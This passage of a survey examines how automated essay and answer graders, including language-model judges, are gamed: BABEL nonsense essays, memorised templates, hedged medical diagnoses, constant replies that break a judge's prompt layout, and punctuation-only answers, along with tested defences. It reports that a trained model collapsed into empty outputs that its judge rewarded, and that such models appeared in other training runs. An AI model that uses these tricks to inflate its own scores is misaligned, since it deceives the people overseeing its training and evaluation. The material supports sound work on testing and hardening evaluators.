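Higgins and Heilman tested how length, words from the question, and general academic words affected scores from three open-source engines that had done well in a public contest for scoring short answers. The patent reports results for the three engines on ten questions. One engine was much weaker than the others. On four of the questions, the most effective combination of changes raised its scores by more than a point on average. Just repeating the answer two extra times raised them by 0.18 points. All three engines gave some credit for words copied from the question. Higgins and Heilman noted that you can't estimate an engine's susceptibility to these tactics from its design alone.

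Score lift can differ from score inflation because changing an answer may also change the score it deserves. Suppose an answer deserves a 2 and gets a 2. After a string of stray words is added, human readers would give it a 1, but the engine gives it a 2.5. The engine's score has risen by 0.5, which is the lift, but it is now 1.5 too high, which is the inflation. If a change improves the answer, the lift overstates the problem. An expert therefore has to read at least a sample of the changed answers.

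The patent's three changes, applied in different amounts, can produce 53 altered versions of each answer, and the method selects the combination that raises scores the most. With that many to choose from, the largest increase will be partly due to chance, so a careful tester would measure the selected combination again on new answers.

### BABEL

These experiments altered real answers, but Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, wanted to know how an essay with the right surface features and no meaning would score. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL) over four weeks, meeting once a week. The user types up to three keywords, and the program produces mostly well-formed sentences full of long, rare words. One of its essays, on snow and holidays, contains the line "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

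Perelman reports that all four engines the group could access, including e-rater, gave the essays high scores. He submitted 19 pairs of essays to e-rater through ETS's practice website for the GRE. All 38 scored between 4 and 6, and 16 got a 6. He compares e-rater's features to a house full of books, whose owner probably reads a lot, although an interior decorator could also have bought the books by the foot.

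He also argues that length was crucial, because all but two of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words, just under the limit of 1,000. But he doesn't give the lengths of the essays that scored 4 or 5, and if most of those were just as long, length wouldn't explain the difference in scores. The Gettysburg Address may be a better example. It has 271 words, and it got only 2s and 3s when Mark Shermis, a supporter of automated scoring, ran it through several early engines.

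Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 questions from five writing tasks in three exams. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, which had new measures of grammar and coherence, gave somewhat lower scores on three of the tasks. Scores hardly moved on a fourth task and didn't change on the fifth, in which candidates compare two sources.

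The researchers then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to detect BABEL essays from e-rater's feature measurements. The training data included BABEL essays and honest essays with similar e-rater scores. The detector correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a separate test set, 21,851 of which came from BABEL.

The detector could do this because BABEL used much rarer and longer words than students do. Cahill and colleagues calculated a statistic that is 0 when two groups have the same distribution of a feature and 1 when the groups don't overlap. It was 1.00 for word rarity on all five tasks and at least 0.97 for word length. It was at most 0.37 for mechanical errors, where a good student's essay may also be nearly perfect. The detector learned where the range of real candidates' vocabulary ends, whereas a weighted average keeps adding points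 as words get rarer, even beyond that range.

To check whether the detector also flags honest essays, the researchers ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams. Their breakdown by task adds up to 90 flags, or about one essay in 4,800. The 76 flags reported in their abstract come from only one of the five tasks. Of the 90 flagged essays, human raters had declared 58 unscorable, given 31 a score of 1, and given one a 2. In an exam, a flag would send the essay to another human rater, so mistakes at this rate would do very little harm.

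Cahill and colleagues print one flagged essay that has "characteristic predators" where you would expect "natural predators" and calls the reading section the "perusing" section. It reads as if somebody had replaced words in another text with synonyms. If so, the detector had found a kind of gaming it wasn't trained on.

The researchers also tried a more general test, which doesn't need examples from BABEL. It measures how closely related the words in an essay are, using a language database to score the similarity of each pair. BABEL essays averaged 0.093 on both tasks in an English proficiency exam. Real essays averaged 0.132 on the opinion task, but only 0.103 on the task that compares two sources.

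As a rough estimate, if the scores follow bell curves with the standard deviations that Cahill and colleagues report, a cut-off of 0.099 would catch about 98% of the BABEL essays on either task. It would also flag about 2% of honest opinion essays and more than a third of honest comparison essays, so a single cut-off for the whole exam would be unworkable.

### Did the detector solve the problem?

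Perelman thought the detector for BABEL essays solved the wrong problem. Candidates can't run BABEL during an exam, but they can memorise long words and learn to pad their sentences, and he argued that the detector would almost certainly miss essays written that way. He also noted that the new e-rater still gave BABEL essays middling to high scores, since the detector added a warning but did not correct the score.

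There is less disagreement on the first point than the tone suggests. Cahill and colleagues also wrote that students were unlikely to produce such text in an exam, and that essays with only some nonsense might be harder to identify. They wanted e-rater to have better measures of meaning. Their study shows that ETS could block pure BABEL essays with almost no effect on honest candidates. But there is no sign that any of the 434,656 essays came from BABEL, so the study doesn't show that the detector would stop anyone who was gaming the exam.

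BABEL's results show that a nonsensical essay could get e-rater's highest score. They don't show that it could get a 6 on the GRE, because the practice website used e-rater alone, while in the real exam a person also read every essay. According to ETS's website in 2020, as quoted by Perelman, the final score was the average of the human and e-rater scores if the two closely agreed. If they didn't, a second person read the essay and e-rater's score no longer counted. A BABEL essay would have failed at that point. Gaming e-rater could still have raised a score slightly, for instance from 3 to 3.5, if ETS counted a one-point gap as close agreement.

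Bejar and colleagues changed at most 5% of the words in an essay, while BABEL generated every word. Neither side tested anything in between, such as an essay by a coached candidate who pads every paragraph and uses 40 memorised words. Perelman's prediction about such essays is unconfirmed but plausible, because the detector relies on extreme values that a human writer would rarely reach.

There is some indirect evidence from the GRE. Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did, but did not do this for essays from Taiwan, where the language is the same. ETS researchers quoted by Perelman suggested that coaching schools in mainland China might be responsible, because they have students memorise long passages. Human raters would mark an essay down if they recognised such a passage as slightly off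 topic, while e-rater would score it well for grammar and organisation. This was only one possible explanation, and later work at ETS suggested that e-rater was too lenient on grammar and gave too much credit for length.

### Templates

Memorising a complete essay works only if you can guess the question. A large pool of questions makes this impractical, so many candidates now memorise a template, a fixed text with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) studies templates in the Pearson Test of English, which people take to qualify for jobs, university places and visas. Forums, influencers and coaching companies offer templates online as a sure way to get a high score.

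Samant and colleagues print an example template with about 225 fixed words and four gaps. A candidate who uses it announces a trend, disagrees with a worry about it, lists benefits that almost anything could have, and concludes that these are too great to ignore. If the candidate puts three words in each gap, about 95% of the essay comes from the template.

The fixed text of a memorised template supplies nearly everything that an engine like e-rater measures, including an introduction and a conclusion, linking phrases, varied sentences, advanced vocabulary and few errors. Candidates fill the gaps with words from the question. A detector like the one for BABEL would be unlikely to flag the result, because a reasonably fluent writer has usually written the template and the measurements fall within the normal range. The sign of a template is that other candidates have submitted the same sentences.

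Human raters also find templates hard to spot. In one exercise at Pearson, two raters independently decided whether each of 4,000 essays used a template. They agreed on 77%, with a kappa of 0.446. Samant and colleagues explain that a rater who sees a template for the first time usually gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt. The rater realises that the earlier essays should have been flagged too only after seeing nearly the same text several times. Many learners also start with a memorised opening and then write a good deal themselves, and raters differ on how much memorised text is acceptable.

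Pearson's detector uses a list of known templates, cut into smaller pieces so that it can recognise a mixture of several. It compares each short run of words in the essay with these pieces and with the text of the question. The comparison counts how many characters would have to change to make the two match, so altering a word or two doesn't defeat it. The program then calculates the number and percentage of words in the essay that match neither the templates nor the question. A random forest uses these and similar figures to decide whether the essay relies heavily on a template.

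The researchers used a list of templates instead of training a neural network on the essays directly, because they expected the network to learn the particular templates in the training data and miss new ones. They can add a new template to the list without retraining the model.

Pearson trained the detector on 213 essays and tested it on another 106. Experts had found heavy use of templates in 55 of the test essays, and the detector caught 32 of them (58.2%). It flagged none of the other 51. Pearson set it up to be cautious because wrongly accusing a candidate is worse than missing a template. However, 51 essays are too few to prove that the detector rarely flags essays wrongly. Even if it did so nearly 6% of the time, a sample of that size would contain no false accusations about one time in twenty. Pearson also checks a sample of flagged essays by hand before choosing how strict the detector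 should be in the exam.

After Pearson released the first version, the detection rate fell steadily. Recent essays and posts on social media showed that candidates had switched to new templates rather than given them up. Each update since has found more templates at first, then fewer as candidates heard about it. Samant and colleagues don't give the percentages, so it's unclear how much gaming remains between updates.

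However, more online videos now explain that a template alone won't earn a high score. They tell candidates to answer the question, fill the gaps with more than single words, and use correct grammar in the parts they add. Gaming the exam this way takes more effort, because candidates have to write a fair amount of correct English about the topic, which is close to what the exam is supposed to test.

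### Short medical answers and neural graders

Newer graders often replace hand-picked features with an embedding, a long series of numbers that a neural network produces from each text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the grader can compare a new answer with old ones even if they share few words. But a wrong answer about the right subject may also get an embedding close to those of correct answers.

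*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews some of the resulting failures. In one experiment, a grader accepted a random string of letters as a correct answer. In others, researchers tried to make graders err by adding a few irrelevant but carefully chosen words. Such graders can miss the absence of an answer, and they can also react to small changes that a human examiner would ignore.

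Their own study tested a grader called ACTA, from the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis. ACTA finds the most similar answer among those that people have already marked, and if the two are similar enough, it gives the new answer the same mark. The data came from a real exam, with 36,735 answers to 71 questions. On ordinary answers ACTA did almost as well as human markers, with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and 1 is perfect.)

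The researchers then simulated three things a student might do without knowing the answer. The first was to copy words from the question, much as pupils did with their keyword lists on Edgenuity. The second was to summarise the case, which the researchers did using ChatGPT. The third was to list the correct diagnosis along with plausible wrong ones, a mixed answer that the exam's rules count as incorrect.

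The table shows how often each grader accepted these answers, which is its false positive rate.

| Gamed answer | ACTA before retraining | ACTA retrained on all three kinds | ACTA retrained on the other two kinds | Five models voting, retrained on the other two kinds | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3% |
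| Mixed answer | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 7.6% | 1% |

Before retraining, mixed answers were by far the most successful. All the simulated ones contained the correct diagnosis, but a real student couldn't be sure of including it. Suppose a student has three diagnoses in mind, each with a 25% chance of being right. Listing all three would include the right one 75% of the time, so at ACTA's original acceptance rate of 43.5%, the list would earn the mark about 33% of the time (0.75 × 43.5%), compared with 25% for choosing one diagnosis.

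The first defence was to retrain ACTA on 70% of the gamed answers, labelled as incorrect, and test it on the rest. All three rates fell sharply, and performance on real answers stayed high. The student's list of three diagnoses would now succeed only about 3% of the time, so the student would do much better to commit to one.

Students may invent a trick that the developers haven't thought of. To simulate this, the researchers retrained the grader on two kinds of gamed answer and tested it on the third. The rate fell from 18.9% to 4.0% for summaries and from 43.5% to 6.7% for mixed answers, but rose slightly for copied words, from 6.1% to 6.7%. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues write that training on mixed answers markedly improved resistance to both of the other kinds, but their figures support this only for summaries.

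The exception may have occurred because the grader had too few gamed examples to learn from. The researchers had 14,657 simulated answers with copied words, but only 573 summaries and 584 mixed answers, so leaving out the answers with copied words removed more than 90% of the gamed examples.

They also combined ACTA with four other language models trained on medical or scientific text. When all five had been trained on all three kinds of gaming, a majority vote lowered the acceptance rates a little further, to between 1.5% and 3.5%. The vote accepted 7.6% of mixed answers when the models hadn't been trained on them, which is worse than ACTA alone. Individually, the five models accepted between 6.7% and 9.3% of these answers. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority would have accepted only about 0.5%, so the models were evidently making many of the same mistakes. A statistical method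 that learned how much weight to give each model did better than simple voting on new kinds of gaming, but its rate of 6.8% on mixed answers was no improvement on ACTA.

Finally, the researchers asked GPT-4 to mark the answers, with no retraining. The best of their three prompts contained only the question and the student's answer. GPT-4 accepted just 1% of the mixed answers but 11% of those with copied words. Each figure comes from only 100 answers, so the true rate could easily be about 5% for mixed answers and anywhere from 6% to 19% for those with copied words. GPT-4 marked 93 of 100 real answers correctly.

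GPT-4's explanations show that it sometimes rejected a correct answer because of a small spelling mistake, and that it could accept "heart disease" where the question required a specific condition. It also gave credit for summaries that listed the right symptoms without naming the disease. When the answer was a string of general words from the question, GPT-4 sometimes worked out the diagnosis itself and then marked the student's answer correct.

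## Answers without content that language-model judges accept

GPT-4 accepted general words taken from the question as a diagnosis. Some language-model judges even give high marks to submissions unrelated to the question, including the same reply to every question and a single punctuation mark.

### The same reply to every question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model" in three chatbot benchmarks judged by GPT-4 Turbo. A null model is a few lines of code that return the same text whatever the question. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto compare each answer with a baseline chatbot's, and MT-Bench scores each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers prepared the null model's reply without using the benchmarks' questions.

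They first tried replies that praised themselves as accurate, complete and deserving of a high rating, but these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The reply that worked instead disrupted the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the judge could no longer identify which text was the submission. The table gives results for the original handwritten reply and for the automatically tuned version.

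| Benchmark | Constant reply, written by hand | Constant reply, tuned | Best verified chatbot at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate corrected for length) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval's correction for length raised the tuned reply's win rate by almost 10 points, from 76.9%, because the reply was short.

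A benchmark's operators could catch a null model by noticing 805 identical answers, but this check can't catch a contributor who submits only one text. The trick also works with real answers. When Zheng and colleagues added their text to the end of GPT-3.5's answers, the win rate passed 90% with an open model as judge.

This reply took technical skill to make and is closer to an attack on the software's security than to the padding and templates described in earlier sections. The finding that self-praise failed is probably more relevant to ordinary contributors.

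Zheng and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions are easier to mislead in this way, but their evidence is thin. The handwritten reply won 2.9% of comparisons when Llama 3 8B was the judge and 0.4% with the larger Llama 3 70B. Both rates are far lower than with GPT-4 Turbo, which fits the idea, but the idea doesn't explain why the larger Llama model was misled less often than the smaller one. (In one of the two possible orders of the answers, the reply did improve its chances with the larger model and not with the smaller one.) After tuning, the reply won about 95% of comparisons with both Llama models, so their initial resistance did not protect them.

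### Punctuation marked as correct

AlpacaEval has no reference answers, so its judge has to decide what a good answer is. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges accept submissions that contain no answer, even when the judges are given the correct one.

The researchers discovered this by accident while training a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 30,000 questions. The model wrote several answers to each question, a judge marked each one right or wrong, and the training made answers like the accepted ones more likely. The judge was a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5 72B. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's outputs were the same two-word heading with no solution below it. The judge accepted about 90% of all the outputs.

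Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such replies. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were stock openings that announce a solution without giving one. The judges saw the question, the reference answer and the reply, and had to output yes or no. The prompt for general-purpose models told them to output no if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every yes was an error.

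The table shows the false positive rate for each kind of question, averaged over the ten replies. The last column shows the highest rate any single reply reached on any of the five kinds.

| Judge | General subjects | Open reasoning questions | Grade-school maths | High-school maths | Competition maths | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
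| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% |

Judges usually accepted stock openings more often than punctuation, but Claude accepted a blank space most often, as the answer to 57.7% of the high-school problems. A platform could reject blank or wordless submissions before they reach the judge. It couldn't just require a minimum length, because the right answer to a maths problem may be a single digit.

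Measuring agreement with human markers on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem. Qwen2.5 72B agreed with the markers more closely (a kappa of 0.88) than Qwen2.5 7B did (0.80), so a developer would naturally choose the larger model. But averaged over the five kinds of question, the larger model accepted 66.8% of the empty replies and the smaller one accepted 12.6%.

### Why judges say yes to nothing

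Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest error rate but hardly agreed with human markers. The error rate was much higher at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution. Because the two match, the judge would output yes without considering the submission. GPT-4 seems to have done something similar when it gave medical students credit for diagnoses it had made itself.

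To test this, the researchers removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5 72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths and from 78.7% to 2.8% on high-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open reasoning questions. The result is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because removing the question leaves little in the prompt except two short texts, which may make the difference between them easier to detect.

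The rates in the table are also mixed evidence for the hypothesis that judges accept empty replies because they have solved the problem themselves. If so, they should accept more of them on easy problems than on hard ones. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2.5 72B did have lower rates on competition maths than on grade-school maths. But Llama 3 70B's rate was slightly higher on competition maths, and Claude's was six times as high. Claude is the judge in which Zhao and colleagues had noticed the habit of solving the question first, so the hypothesis probably explains some of the errors at most.

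The wording of the prompt may matter a great deal. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5 72B accepted a blank or a punctuation mark on 70% to 87% of high-school maths problems. Huang, Zeng and colleagues ran a similar test on 471 maths problems in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), and the same model accepted meaningless symbols only 0.4% of the time. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' prompt, their usual prompt for judges without special training left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense such as a random string. Both differences could have lowered the rate, although the problems and symbols also differed. In Huang and colleagues' test, a version of the model specialised in maths still accepted the symbols 18.9% of the time.

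### What the defences achieved

Zheng and colleagues tested whether keeping a benchmark's real prompt secret would protect it. They tuned the constant reply on four reworded versions of AlpacaEval's prompt and tried it on the official one, with Llama 3 8B as judge. It won 92.1% of comparisons, compared with 95.4% for a reply tuned on the official prompt. The reworded prompts had the same task and much the same structure, so the result gives little evidence about randomised rubrics, which also change the criteria.

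They also tried filtering out odd text with GPT-2, an older language model, which they used to measure perplexity. Perplexity is high when a text contains words that the model would not have predicted. The researchers set the limit at the highest perplexity of any genuine answer from GPT-4 Turbo, so that the filter would reject none of those answers. The handwritten reply, which had won 76.8% of comparisons, stayed below the limit. A stricter limit might have caught it but would also have rejected some genuine answers.

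Zhao and colleagues asked four judges with a reference answer to reason step by step before deciding, and took the majority of five verdicts from each. Averaged over all the questions, the rate at which Qwen2.5 72B accepted answers without content fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On grade-school maths, Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Llama 3 8B's rate on high-school maths fell from 85.6% to 42.5%. The experiment changed the reasoning and the voting together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the changes.

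Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write solutions to 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 marked answers. They kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as wrong, since a first sentence usually just restates the task. After they trained Qwen2.5 7B on the original set plus these fragments, its average acceptance rate for the ten replies fell to 0.1%, although the training data contained none of the ten. The retrained judge's kappa with human markers on ordinary answers was 0.90, which shows that it was not simply rejecting everything.

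Ordinary training, without the truncated solutions, accounts for most of the improvement. Other researchers had already trained the same model on the original 160,000 answers alone, and that judge accepted 1.1% of the empty replies on average. However, it still accepted one of the replies on 11.5% of the open reasoning questions. The highest rate after training with the truncated solutions was 2.9%.

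Ordinary training doesn't always make a judge harder to fool. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on about 20,000 examples of correct marking. The judge became more accurate on real answers, but it accepted meaningless symbols more often, 29.5% of the time compared with 23.6% before. When they used it to train another model, that model's rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps while its real performance collapsed. Most of the outputs that fooled the judge were a single symbol or a long run of gibberish.

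This judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Huang and colleagues also tested two xVerify judges, which other researchers had trained to give a verdict directly. They accepted at most 1.1% of each main kind of fake answer, and a model trained with the larger one showed no sign of gaming it. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives a misleading submission more chances to influence the judge. The jump in Qwen2.5 7B's error rate when it had to reason is consistent with this. But a direct verdict isn't enough to prevent the problem, because Llama 3 70B also answered with only a yes or no and accepted most of the empty replies.

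Zhao and colleagues didn't use their retrained judge to train another model, which would have been a harder test. *AdvJudge-Zero*, by Li, Wu and Liu, tested a similar defence this way, according to *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's 2026 review of 58 studies of such errors. With the original judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Retraining the judge on short texts that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A fresh search still found texts that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

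Gupta and Joshi also explain why a weakness like this does more damage than its average rate suggests. In one experiment they review, researchers reversed the judge's verdict on 40% of the questions, and a model trained on those verdicts still solved 72% of a set of maths problems, compared with 76% after training with correct verdicts. In another, the judge accepted every answer that contained a particular word, and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A contributor who finds an error that the judge makes reliably can exploit it every time, which isn't possible with random errors.

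### Padding and hedging against a reference answer

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (January 2026). Like Zhao and colleagues, they studied judges that compare a submission with a reference answer, but used submissions with content. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5 7B answered more than 3,500 questions from two difficult benchmarks in four ways. The plain answers were three or four sentences long and the padded ones 10 to 15. For hedged answers, the model could mention several possibilities if it was unsure. For self-contradictory answers, the model saw the original multiple-choice options, gave the one it thought was right near the start, and presented a wrong one as equally valid near the end.

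Four judges marked the results, and Khatore and colleagues report that all three tactics usually lowered the average mark. One question was how the wavelengths in the spectrum of a lithium ion compare with those of hydrogen. The plain answer was that they are one ninth as long. A contributor who knew this would gain nothing by giving the hedged answer, which was that they are shorter, often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number.

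The exception was the smallest judge, Gemma 2 2B. On one benchmark it gave some of the gamed answers higher marks than the plain ones, and it sometimes marked every answer in a set as correct.

### Yes/no verdicts or partial credit

Khatore and colleagues had each judge mark the answers twice, once with a yes or no and once with partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. On the harder benchmark, hedging succeeded on 0% to 9.4% of questions under yes/no marking, depending on the judge, the model and the type of question. Under partial credit, it succeeded on 13.0% to 48.9%.

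The definitions of success explain some of this gap. Under yes/no marking, hedging succeeded only if it changed the mark from wrong to right, while under partial credit any increase counted, even from 0.3 to 0.4. Neither figure accounts for the questions on which hedging lowered the mark, so the average marks give a fairer comparison. Hedged answers had a higher average than plain ones in 5 of 16 combinations under yes/no marking and in 7 of 16 under partial credit. Most of these gains were small enough to be chance, as each combination covers only about 100 questions.

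The earlier example of a student who lists three diagnoses can be turned into a general rule for when hedging pays. Suppose a contributor has k possible answers in mind, each with probability p of being right, and the judge gives an average credit of c to a list that contains the right one. Listing them all earns kpc marks on average and choosing one earns p, so listing is better when:

kpc > p, or c > 1/k

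Listing three candidate answers scores better than guessing one of them if such lists earn more than a third of a mark on average. A judge that gives half marks for partly right answers exceeds that threshold. A yes/no judge that accepts one such list in five falls below it, but the medical grader ACTA exceeded it before being retrained. Yes/no marking therefore discourages hedging only if the judge is strict about mixed answers. It also has the drawback of giving a nearly correct answer the same mark as a blank one.

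### Why the results differ

Khatore and colleagues' judges had grounds to reject hedged or contradictory answers, which contain claims that conflict with the reference, whereas a punctuation mark contains no claims. Their prompt also told the judge that it didn't need to assess correctness, only whether the response matched the reference, which may have discouraged it from solving the question.

The two studies' results also depend on which judges they tested. Both used Qwen2.5 7B, which was among the more resistant general-purpose models in Zhao and colleagues' test. Khatore and colleagues didn't test Llama 3 70B or Qwen2.5 72B, the two large models that accepted most of the empty replies.

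The studies also measured different things. Khatore and colleagues compared each gamed answer with an honest attempt at the same question, so hedging looked bad whenever the model would have been right. Zhao and colleagues measured how often an empty reply earned the mark. Someone who can't answer the question at all benefits from even a 12.6% chance of a mark, and typing a stock phrase takes a few seconds.

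Khatore and colleagues didn't adapt their tactics to the judge's verdicts. Their results support using reference answers against casual padding and hedging, but they don't show how accurately these judges would grade a contributor who keeps trying new wordings.

### Newer judges

No one seems to have published a repeat of either content-free test on the leading models of 2026. Gupta and Joshi's review, which covers work up to September 2026, still relies on Zhao and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o and o1. In the closest follow-up they describe, Li, Wu and Liu tested open models. Realistic short additions to an answer fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time, and judges based on Qwen or Gemma at most 23% of the time.

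Newer models may well do better, because developers have known about the problem since 2025. But the rates at which older judges accepted empty answers varied so much with the model, the subject and the prompt that they are a poor guide to any particular new judge. Checking a judge before using it takes only some questions, their reference answers and a few empty replies.

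## Polished submissions with weak substance

Fluent, on-topic AI-written text that is thin, wrong or partly invented is much harder to catch than an empty reply, which a careful reader spots at once. The checks described so far mostly let it through. ETS's coherence test looks for barely related words, but chatbots don't write that way. Pearson's template detector looks for sentences that other candidates have already used, but a chatbot words its essay somewhat differently each time. A perplexity filter rejects improbable text, but chatbots write more predictably than people do.

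A grader has to check the content of such a text to catch it. Suppose somebody submits a report claiming that prices rose 12% in a survey of 400 shops, and cites an earlier paper with a similar result. The grader can compare the 12% with the report's own table and check whether the conclusion follows from the figures. It has to open the earlier paper to find out whether that paper supports the claim. Reading can't show whether anybody visited the 400 shops, so somebody has to examine the raw data or phone some of the shops.

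### AI-written exam essays

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024), ten language models each answered two GRE questions 100 times, in essays of about 500 words. Professional GRE raters marked the 2,000 essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that AI had written them, and the automated grader e-rater scored the same essays. The table gives the average scores for six of the models.

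| Model | Trained raters | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater's average score was higher than the raters' for all ten models. The difference was between 0.30 and 0.79 points for nine of them, but 2.22 for the oldest Llama model. The raters gave 78% of that model's essays a 2 or less, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or more, so e-rater must have scored at least 56.5% of them two or more points higher than the raters did. In the 2001 experiment, specialists set out to fool an earlier e-rater, and only 27% of the essays they expected to score too high had a gap that large.

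The better models wrote decent essays. GPT-4o's average score falls between "adequate" and "strong" on the GRE scale. But e-rater gave the top mark to 31.5% of GPT-4o's essays, while human raters gave it to only 6.5%. Some of e-rater's measurements may help explain why people were less impressed. Zhong and colleagues' averages, converted back from logarithms, imply that a typical GPT-4o essay had about 12 structural parts of 44 words each, while a typical human essay from 2021 had about 8 parts of 73 words. The AI essays made more points but developed each one less, and they had fewer errors in grammar and punctuation.

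Hao argues that the results don't mean e-rater is flawed, because AI has changed the conditions it was built for. That is fair to its designers but doesn't help people who rely on the scores. Hao wants future graders to give more weight to evidence, reasoning and depth of analysis, and less to surface features.

Human readers can also overrate polished essays if the rubric gives many points for polish. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three readers marked 6 Korean student essays and 24 AI essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points. The AI essays averaged 18.35 points more. Two criteria, spelling and a register suited to the genre, accounted for 8.19 of those points, and every reader gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. The students had the highest average, or tied for it, on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, where the readers agreed poorly.

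Without the two criteria, the AI essays would still be about 10 points ahead. Six student essays are far too few to prove that AI writes better than Korean students, but the example shows how much of a score can come from criteria on which AI text almost never loses a point.

### Language models as essay markers

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays against seven criteria, using four sets of instructions. ChatGPT's average mark was higher than the human average in all but one case, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). For one essay, the ChatGPT and human marks differed by 40 points out of 100.

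ChatGPT gave weak essays higher marks than the human markers had and strong essays lower ones, which the averages don't show. In May 2026, the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* described the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which marked 761 psychology essays from three British universities. On average, every model gave essays that examiners had marked at 75 several points less, and essays they had marked at 50 several points more. The models also gave more credit than the examiners did for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences.

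An automated marker that pulls marks toward the middle helps people who submit weak work, even if its average mark is exactly right. Suppose it halves every essay's distance from 60. An essay that deserves 30 then gets 45, and one that deserves 80 gets 70. If the pass mark is 40, the weak essay passes without its author using any trick. Part of this pattern would also appear with a second human marker, because some essays with very low marks were just unlucky with the first one.

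AI sometimes gives lower marks than people do. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4, on two sets of American school essays and one set by university students learning English. On one of the school sets, most of the models' marks were lower than the human ones. Agreement between models and human raters was poor throughout. On the school essays, the kappa between a model and a human rater was at most 0.30, compared with 0.72 between the two human raters.

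Mathew and colleagues found that models scored short, underdeveloped essays too high and long, well-developed essays with small language errors too low. This seems to contradict the finding that AI markers overvalue length. Perhaps the human markers differed more than the models did. The school raters gave much higher marks to longer essays, while a university examiner may care less about length.

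Both habits would favour a thin AI-written essay, which would lose few marks for weak development and have few small errors to penalise. This is only a prediction, because Mathew and colleagues didn't test AI-written essays. Careful design can also make a big difference. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that models scored Estonian national exam essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, though it recommends leaving the final decision to people.

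### Is the answer right?

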